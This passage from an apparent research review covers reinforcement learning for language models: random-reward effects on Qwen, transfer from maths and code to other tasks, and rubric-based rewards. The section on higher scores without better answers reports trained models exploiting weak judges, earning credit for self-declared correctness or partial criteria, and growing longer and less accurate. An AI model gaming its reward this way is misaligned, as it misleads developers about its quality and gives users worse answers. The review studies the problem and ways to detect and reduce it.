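Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, and the model predicted the code's output because it had no way to run it. These responses were correct 61% of the time, much more often than the others. Under random rewards, the share with code eventually rose to about 96%. Shao and colleagues got much of the same benefit without training by making the model begin its response with a sentence about using Python, which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

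Random rewards shouldn't favour code over anything else, since they raise each response's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a 1% chance can't rise above 1.2%, while a token with a 90% chance has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which could strengthen whatever the model already does most. When the team switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and scores rose or fell by chance.

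Other researchers dispute this explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe work that found the clipping bias too small to carry a useful signal, and that also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's responses are. The MATH-500 problems also appear to have been in Qwen's training data, which may contribute to its gains on that test. On the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to be in the training data, the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

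Part of the improvement from RL may reflect a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse when researchers put questions in the company's official chat format, so studies that use this format probably underestimate what the models could do before RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat showing the model a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

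Correct rewards seem to do more than bring out the coding habit. When Qwen was trained with them, its use of code rose at first and then fell as it became better at reasoning in ordinary language. Qwen still improved when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python. They nevertheless think that RL, at least at the scale of open-source projects, mainly triggers abilities that models already have.

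Much of the evidence on RL comes from Qwen models. A 20-point gain on one of them doesn't show that a new reward works, because random rewards can produce the same gain. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods on other models. One rewards agreement with the model's own most common answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen but often failed to improve Llama or OLMo. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they warn that such gains may not reflect any improvement in ability. A convincing study would include a run with random rewards on the same model, a well-prompted baseline and at least one model from another family.

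## Whether reasoning learned on maths and code carries over

A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but people also want AI systems to give advice, write reports and decide which experiment to run next. Developers who rely on RL with automatic checks are therefore counting on transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

Training on maths may make a model better at programming, where answers are also checkable and careful step-by-step work also helps. This is near transfer, while an improvement in the model's advice or prose would be far transfer. Much more evidence supports near transfer, and that evidence is easy to mistake for evidence of far transfer.

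The argument for far transfer has four premises:

1. Maths and code exercise general steps, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking results and backtracking after a mistake.
2. RL strengthens these steps, and not only tricks that are specific to a subject.
3. Work without checkable answers uses the same steps.
4. The quality of that work depends on these steps enough for the improvement to matter.

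The argument fails if any one of them is false. A model could become much better at catching its own mistakes and still write dull speeches, because mistakes aren't usually what makes a speech dull.

### The steps that maths and code exercise

Maths and code probably exercise general reasoning steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to re-examine its own reasoning during training, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe similar changes in a much larger model. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks with hidden tests. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke a previously working feature.

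Mehta and colleagues then compared the model's work before and after training. One task was to build a feature that met 20 requirements. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. Another task was to write a program to decompress Zstandard files, with no copy of the standard software to test it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so it could create test files and check whether its decompressor recovered the originals.

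Scores rose on all six outside coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the model went from 67.4% to 82.0%. On the 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon, where agents work for hours on a complete system, it went from solving one to solving five. The pooled improvement is too large to be due to chance, even on benchmarks that came out after the team collected its training data. But the results come from a single training run, and the examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they are bound to show it at its best. The three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

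The habits they describe are general enough to be useful in many jobs, but every training task came with a precise specification. People who ask for advice often don't know exactly what they need, and working that out can be the hardest part of helping them. Maths problems and well-specified coding tasks give a model little practice at this.

How well training carries over may depend less on a task's subject than on what the task requires of the model. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four simulated settings at a time and tested it in the other three. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, carried over to a simulated science laboratory better than training in a simulated household did, even though household tasks look much more like laboratory tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because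 Sokoban requires more planning and makes the model sift through more information at each step. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions the model saw in training improved its performance in other settings, which supports the second part of their explanation.

This is encouraging for the idea that models learn general reasoning steps, but Liu and colleagues were mainly trying to stop training from harming performance in unfamiliar settings. In their early experiments, that performance fell as training continued. Letting the model reason step by step during training helped to preserve it.

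### Practice against imitation

RL can teach a model more than subject-specific tricks. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports on a model trained with RL to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software can prove that a program is correct. The model's success rate in Verus, a similar system for the language Rust, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, even though the share of its Verus code that couldn't be parsed also rose, from 51.0% to 70.4%. The improvement therefore probably came from a better way of approaching the task rather than from learning Verus syntax.

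Other researchers have compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

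The difference was far greater in a navigation task. Chu and colleagues trained the model to give compass directions, such as "north", and then asked it for relative ones, such as "left". Accuracy at each step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning. Part of the benefit of RL seems to come from practice at correcting mistakes. In the card game, a verifier commented on each answer and the model could try again. Success under the new rule improved by about 6 points with ten rounds of this, and by half a point with one.

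These results are weaker evidence of transfer than the paper's title suggests. The model was still playing the same card game or following the same kind of route, which is a smaller leap than going from maths to code. The model also needed fine-tuning before RL could get started, because its original answers were too rambling to score.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer over a greater distance. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems, about 47,000 in all. One copy practised with GRPO, while the other imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

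| Test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

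Both methods worked well on maths, but imitation badly damaged abilities largely unrelated to maths. Huan and colleagues asked each model to write an email resigning from a job, and compared its word choices with the base model's. After RL, only 14 tokens had changed their place in the base model's ranking of likely next tokens, compared with 158 after imitation. The 158 included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a maths solution but not in a resignation email. RL probably does less damage because the model learns from text it wrote itself.

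It is safer to conclude that RL preserves other abilities than that it improves them. The largest gain outside maths, on ACPBench, is suspect because the base model started at 10.7%, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3%. The two teams may have set the test up differently, but the lower score probably means that the model often failed to present its answers properly.

The summary figures have the same weakness. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

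transferability index = average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on maths × 100

For RL, the index on tests that need little reasoning is about 29, but nearly all of this comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%, which inflates the relative gain. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The paper also reports an average of 60.0 for the RL model on reasoning tests outside maths, but the four scores it lists average about 51.

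RL's advantage over imitation also appears in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitation and then by RL. It improved on four standard benchmarks, including MATH and AIME, in the RL stage but not in the imitation stage.

How far RL carries over also depends on the subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates statistical guarantees of accuracy for models trained on one of four subjects and tested on another. The guarantee improved on the base model for nine of the 12 pairs. Training on maths worked best, and helped with all three other subjects. SQL, a language for database queries, was the most isolated.

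Training on one task can also teach habits that hurt performance on others. In *Gym-V* (2026), a model trained to cross a frozen lake in a simple game got worse at 2048, a number puzzle. The models harmed most in that study had learned a default strategy that suited the training task but not the new one. We would expect this if RL reweights strategies, as Cheng and colleagues propose.

### From maths to conversation

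A program can check the answers to all the tests so far, including those that Huan and colleagues classify as needing little reasoning. To learn whether open-ended work uses the same steps, researchers have to test models on tasks less like maths.

Some evidence comes from training on office work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), from the same company, attributes this to habits useful in both settings, such as keeping the main goal in mind during small repairs and checking that the work is complete.

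This makes it more plausible that programming and office work rely on the same steps. But the training combined supervised fine-tuning with RL, so the transfer may not have come from RL. The transfer also ran from office work to code, while developers are counting on the reverse, and the RL stage still needed office tasks that it could score.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Where and What to Reward?* by varying the training prompts and the type of reward separately. Usually, a model trained on maths learns from maths problems and a verifier, while a model trained for conversation learns from chat requests and a reward model, so comparing the two can't show whether the prompts or the reward made the difference. Each training run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm.

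The prompts came from three collections: competition maths, questions from many academic subjects, and open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The team could score answers to the first two with either a verifier or a reward model, but could score answers to the chat requests only with a reward model.

Yin and colleagues measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one. The score is the share of wins, adjusted for length because such judges tend to favour long answers. HumanEval tests programming.

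| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Academic subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Academic subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The second row is weaker evidence for far transfer than it first appears. Training on maths with a verifier raised the programming score by 24 points and the conversation score by 26. But training on chat raised the conversation score more than twice as much, and nearly matched maths training on maths. Maths training had a clearer lead only on the AIME, with 14.3% against 11.7%.

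Training on chat requests improved maths almost as much as training on maths problems, which is odd because only 4.4% of the requests concerned maths or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may detect sound reasoning. The base model may also have had most of the ability already, so that almost any sensible RL brought it out. The HumanEval score reached 83.5% with just 1,000 chat prompts. Under either explanation, the improvement in programming doesn't show that maths is especially good for teaching general reasoning.

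The base model's low scores also exaggerate the gains. Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger version, rose from 32.9% to 87.2% on HumanEval after maths RL, but the smaller model had scored 58.5% before any such training. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at programming, so it was probably failing to present its code in a usable form. In a second test of conversation, maths RL cut the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses that ran to the length limit from about a quarter to 3%. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will win many more comparisons, whether or not it reasons any better. On MATH-500, at least, nearly all of the gain did come from fewer reasoning errors.

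Yin and colleagues also started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Maths RL raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. This result is the better guide to what maths RL adds to a finished assistant, but it may understate the benefit. The same maths training raised the model's MATH-500 score by only 3 points, so there was little improvement to carry over.

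Maths training can undo some of the benefit of chat training. When Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on chat and then on maths with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Its score on the second conversation test barely changed, so the loss may be limited to some kinds of request.

These models are tiny by commercial standards, and the judge was itself a language model. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the maths-trained model 8.9% and the chat-trained model 21.9%. The order was the same, but the scores were far lower, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The reward model and the judge may also favour the same features in a response when human readers wouldn't, which would inflate the chat-trained model's score.

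Even so, the experiment counts against the fourth premise, that open-ended work depends heavily on the steps practised in maths. Models with nearly the same scores in maths and programming differed by up to 31 points in conversation. General-Reasoner, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Better reasoning may be necessary for good advice, but these models evidently also needed to learn other things, such as how much to explain and in what tone.

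### Whether released models improve evenly

Commercial models are much larger than those in the controlled experiments, and their training is much more varied. If reasoning learned on maths and code carried over strongly to very different tasks, these models should improve at work without checkable answers at about the same rate as they improve at maths and code.

Huan and colleagues looked for this in more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in maths failed to carry their gains over to other areas. Models trained with RL did better than those trained by imitation, and the training method predicted transfer more reliably than size or architecture. The models also differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison of two copies of Qwen.

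Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks that recent models are becoming more specialised. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he thinks they are steadily improving at programming and difficult maths, but have stagnated or even declined in simple logic and the quality of their language. He argues that early language models seemed general because they had trained on a broad range of text, and that RL now improves only the areas with clear rewards. Hunt is only about 40% confident in this view, and the article cites no test scores for the supposed decline.

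Practice at maths might help a model plan an essay and check it for contradictions, but it is much less clear how it would teach the model to notice that a paragraph is boring. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that open-ended writing has no verifier, and that models optimised without one tend to produce fluent but poor text, which critics call "AI slop".

In METR's study of code, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. Work that passes a test can therefore still be poor in ways the test doesn't measure. METR also compared how maintainers' approval and automated scores changed across models from mid-2024 to late 2025, but described the result as only suggestive.

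Good research judgement is even harder to measure, because it may take years to see whether one question was a better choice than another. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at deduction and at generalising from examples, but fail when they have to invent a cause that nobody has yet described. Einstein had to both think of an explanation for Mercury's orbit and test it. If Zahavy is right, a model could become excellent at testing explanations but remain poor at thinking of them.

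In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that measured capabilities follow the same curve. If so, a rise in maths scores would be a good reason to expect other measured capabilities to improve too.

Ord's objection that benchmarks are weighted towards the tasks developers have chosen for RL applies here. Scores on those tasks could rise smoothly while performance on everything else lagged behind. The claim would be much more persuasive if it held for work that developers had neither trained on nor thought to measure.

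Even a curve that covered everything wouldn't prove transfer, because each new model differs from the last in several ways. More training on human preferences could improve a model's prose, or a change in that training could make it worse, even if the maths training had no effect on it. A good test would compare two versions of a frontier model that differed only in how much RL they had received on maths and code. Experts would judge their prose and advice without knowing which version was which.

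### The bet on many environments

Developers can also train models on tasks outside maths and code. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes what he calls the labs' big research bet, that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will produce general problem-solving skills. An environment is a simulated workplace with tools, a task and a way of checking the result. If the bet is right, a model trained in enough environments should learn to work on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity.

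This bet relies less on transfer than the hope that training on maths will carry over to everything. If the collection of training tasks is broad enough, a new task will usually resemble one of them, so skills will only need to carry over between similar tasks (near transfer).

Optimists also argue that even if models need vastly more practice than people, a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. After that, they say, what matters is how quickly the model can learn within a single session. If its working memory became large enough to hold the equivalent of a new employee's first six months, it might learn a job just by reading about it and trying it.

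Some of the best evidence for training on many tasks comes from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that training a robot-control model on a single task made it worse at handling unfamiliar objects, while training on more tasks made it better. Success rose by up to 58 percentage points when a familiar object appeared in a new scene, and by up to 39 points when the object was new as well. Only some of the RL algorithms tested produced these gains. *Gym-V* likewise found that broad training on visual puzzles transferred to other kinds of puzzle, while narrow training could do harm.

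But the benefit depended on what varied in training. Practice in many scenes helped the robot model most with new scenes, and practice with many objects helped it most with new objects. A model trained in a thousand office environments could therefore still be poorly prepared for tasks that are longer or have unclear instructions, if all its training tasks had clear instructions and finished within an hour.

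Patel worries that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones. He quotes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model may do worse when it is given longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint of the problem, although he admits that he may be reading too much into it. He asks how a model that can't move from short tasks to long ones could go from practising office tasks to building a company.

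The SWE-Marathon result is modest evidence that reasoning does carry over. Mehta and colleagues trained the model on nothing as long as the benchmark's multi-hour projects, yet it solved four more of them after RL. But four is a small number, and building a software system in a few hours is much closer to ordinary programming than to running a business.

Models' slow progress at using computers is evidence that reasoning learned on maths and code doesn't transfer freely. Filing a tax return, for example, requires planning and checking. If those habits carried over freely, models should have learned such tasks without much special practice. Patel attributes the slow progress to a shortage of replica websites to practise on, but that shortage would only hold models back if transfer from other tasks were limited.

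Patel considers the outcome an open question and wonders whether even a trillion dollars' worth of environments would be enough. He would prefer models to keep learning from their daily work, because there they would encounter the mistakes and unwritten rules of real organisations. A model that learned a job within one session would lose most of what it learned afterwards unless developers found a way to store it in the model's parameters.

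The Decoder reports a different objection from Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months. He thinks language models generalise poorly and that most economically important skills barely appear in the existing data. He says even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at complex bioinformatics analyses only about 30% of the time. Most work also depends heavily on context, so it is hard to turn into an environment with a score. A developer can record an expert doing a job well, but the recording doesn't show whether a different approach would have worked better or failed, and RL learns from such comparisons.

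Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data for particular fields. He is starting a business that will sell such data, so he has a financial interest in the forecast. A 30% success rate also can't show that transfer has failed without a figure for earlier models, which might have done much worse. If he is right, models can still improve at this kind of work, but developers will have to pay for each field separately.

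## Supplying reinforcement learning with more tasks and broader rewards

Developers can reward models directly for work other than maths and code, rather than hoping that skills learned on those two will carry over. This requires a way to score work that has no single right answer, and many more tasks for models to practise on.

### Checkable questions in other subjects

Many questions in physics, finance and history also have short, definite answers. For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 such questions from the web. They began with about 5 million questions and instructions, went back to the original web pages, and threw out any question without a clear human-written answer. A Gemini model from Google then picked out about a million questions with short, easily verified answers. After removing the easier maths problems, the team had another Gemini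 model try each question eight times and kept only those it answered correctly on some attempts but not all.

Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers outside maths, such as "4.9 N·m" when the reference answer is "4.9 J". Ma and colleagues therefore trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare answers with the reference. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted as correct, a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and the small model 78.7%. The sample included no answers that Gemini had rejected, so it doesn't show how often the small model accepts wrong ones.

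Despite this large difference between the checkers, the training results differed only slightly. After 120 updates, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 58.1% under the rule-based checker. The rule-based run had levelled off by about update 60, perhaps because the checker rejected whole types of answer, such as lists.

Ma and colleagues also compared training on all subjects with training on only the maths questions. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in per cent. SuperGPQA covers 285 subjects at graduate level.

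| Test | Before RL | Maths only | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.8 | 38.9 | 43.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| Maths (average of seven tests) | 37.0 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

Training on maths alone produced 11.5 of the 13.3 points gained on MMLU-Pro, and a little over half of the gains on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA. Some of this improvement may be transfer from maths to other subjects, and some may come from the base model learning to present its answers properly. Adding the other subjects raised scores by another 2 to 5 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the other subjects again helped on the general tests but not on maths.

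Developers can also turn ordinary prose into questions. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Guo and colleagues in which a language model writes questions and answers based on retrieved passages. The model could write a wrong answer, which training would then reward.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removes the verifier. Its method, VeriFree, trains a model to give the reference answer a higher probability. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA, it matched or beat methods that use a verifier. But it still needs a reference answer, and it should work best when that answer is short, because two good long answers can differ in almost every word.

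### Scoring open-ended work with a rubric

For open-ended work, developers can replace one difficult judgement with several easier ones. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake at 0.9. Suppose someone asks whether to take more ibuprofen for a headache that has lasted three days. The rubric and both responses in this example are invented.

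| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests rest and water | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids recommending a second, similar painkiller | 0.9 | Met | Met |

Response A earns 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, and response B earns 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. GRPO compares these rewards, so training favours responses like A. If the only criterion were matching a reference answer, the formula would give an ordinary verifiable reward.

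Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. Compared with training on scores the judge gave without a rubric, this produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

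A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the benefit came from:

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9 |
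| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones, which makes the method much cheaper, but the model needed the reference answer to write a good rubric. The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, although the difference was only 0.3 points.

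The HealthBench results also have a more serious weakness, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the main tests. A model that had learned to write responses GPT-4o-mini rates highly would also score higher on the tests, even if its answers were no better. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem because its questions are multiple-choice.

Researchers have also used rubrics to train models to plan research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), plans from the trained models did better on many criteria but were more complicated. Human experts reviewed only the machine-learning plans, a jury of language models graded the others, and the team didn't carry out the plans to see whether they worked.

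Rubrics and verifiers may work best together. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and found the mixture better than either alone. Mixing them may also be safer than training on one after the other, since Yin and colleagues saw one measure of conversational ability fall when maths training followed chat training.

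### Higher scores without better answers

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. As with any verifier, the noise mainly slows learning, but a model can learn to exploit the bias.

A judge may overrate responses that declare themselves correct, as one did in *OPD Before RL* (2026). At one checkpoint, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric no longer distinguished between them. The researchers then instructed the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion.

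Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this problem grows. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 updates, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and calculated

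exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel therefore considered most of what the model had newly "learned" worthless. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was giving credit for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements.

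A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

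The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% concerned accuracy or things to avoid. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading or tedious. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. The evidence is also limited because the panel consisted of language models and the team trained each version only once.

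In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. At each update, they randomly removed 30% or 50% of the criteria for each prompt, so a model could not rely on the same trick earning credit every time. They scored all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the rewards comparable.

This helped only partly. A stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science peaked at 67.5% near update 200, then fell to about 46% by update 600. With half the criteria removed, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. Stopping near the peak would have preserved far more of the score than removing criteria did, but a developer who watches only the training judge's score may not know when to stop. In a medical run, the training judge's score kept rising to 72% while the stronger judge's score declined from its peak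 of 31.2%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric, relative to how likely it was with the rubric. In all four main runs, this relative likelihood peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score.

A large developer could also pay for a better judge. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.15 and $0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. If judging a response takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, judging as many rollouts as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would cost about $72,000 instead of $3,200. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a frontier lab. The problem seen with weak judges may therefore be smaller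 in commercial training, but incomplete rubrics could affect any developer.

### Puzzles that come with a checker

Developers also need more tasks, and a program can generate some kinds endlessly. Solving a Sudoku puzzle takes skill, but a few lines of code can check the solution. According to He and colleagues, people had already built collections such as Reasoning Gym by hand, with up to 100 such puzzle types. In ReSyn, a language model writes the puzzle programs.

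Each program has one part that generates a random puzzle at a chosen difficulty, another that states it in words, and a third that checks the answer. In one puzzle, the task is to find the path with the smallest sum across a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. At difficulty 2, the grid has four rows and four columns, and there are 20 possible paths. At difficulty 5, it has seven of each and 924 possible paths, but the checker still finds the smallest sum almost instantly.

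He and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked it to write eight puzzle-generating programs for each. The model also reviewed the programs and revised those that failed. The team then removed any programs whose puzzles didn't become harder as the difficulty setting rose. That left 418 programs, or environments, which produced 16,000 training puzzles.

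After 400 updates on these puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on several other tests. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, although the training included no ordinary maths problems. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, it rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. But with three worked examples in the prompt, the original model scored 70.4% and the trained model 73.2%, so a better prompt could provide part of the gain. On a harder version of the benchmark, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%.

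Running code made the rewards much more reliable. When the language model worked out each reference answer by reasoning in words, the trained model scored 68.8% on Big-Bench Hard. When the language model wrote a program to calculate the answer, the trained model scored 74.9%, almost the same as the 75.2% with separate checkers. Checkers should have a clearer advantage on puzzles that have many valid solutions or that the program that wrote them can't solve.

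A model can also set problems for itself, which researchers call self-play. He and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which agents invent their own challenges, such as web-browsing tasks, and write code to decide whether they have succeeded. This could keep the difficulty at the right level as the model improves. However, the model may keep setting variations of the same problem. Yang and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to randomly block part of the problem-setter's vocabulary.

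### More environments or more problems in each

He and colleagues tested whether it is better to have many environments or many puzzles from each, while keeping the total at about 16,000:

| Environments | Puzzles from each | Big-Bench Hard score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |

The widest range of environments gave the highest score, by at least 4 points, but the score fell when the number of environments rose from 25 to 100. The team drew each set of environments at random and reported one run for each size, so it's hard to separate the effect of variety from chance in the draw.

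More varied training may also have raised benchmark scores through near transfer, because more of the training puzzles resembled the test. He and colleagues chose many of their keywords by showing a language model one problem from each Big-Bench Hard task. A set of 400 environments would cover most of those keywords, while a set of 25 would miss many. The experiment also stopped at 400 environments, so it can't show where the gains level off.

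### Environments for computer use

Puzzles can be posed in text alone, but training an agent to do office work requires an environment with applications and files. Dwarkesh Patel expected such environments to become much easier to build once AI systems could write them. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that does much of this work. A language model turns an instruction into a working computer environment, creating the files and setting up the applications. For RL, each task also has a checker that inspects the computer's final state.

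Tencent divides the work between agents so that a mistake in the task is less likely to reappear in the checker. One agent prepares the starting state and an example of the finished work. Another agent writes the checker without knowing how the first produced its example. The checker must reject the starting state and accept the finished one.

When a language model audited the checkers that had passed that test, it flagged about 18% as inconsistent with their instructions. Of these, 40% were too strict, 23% checked nothing meaningful and 19% checked the wrong thing. Tencent therefore tests each checker on a plausible but wrong result, which it should reject, and on a different correct result, which it should accept. Faulty tasks go back for repair.

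Realistic files also make tasks harder. The real office files that Tencent collected were about six times as large as the ones its language models wrote, and agents took an average of 58.4 steps to complete tasks with them, compared with 38.5 for the model-written files. The same instruction is much harder to follow in a spreadsheet with several sheets and irrelevant columns.

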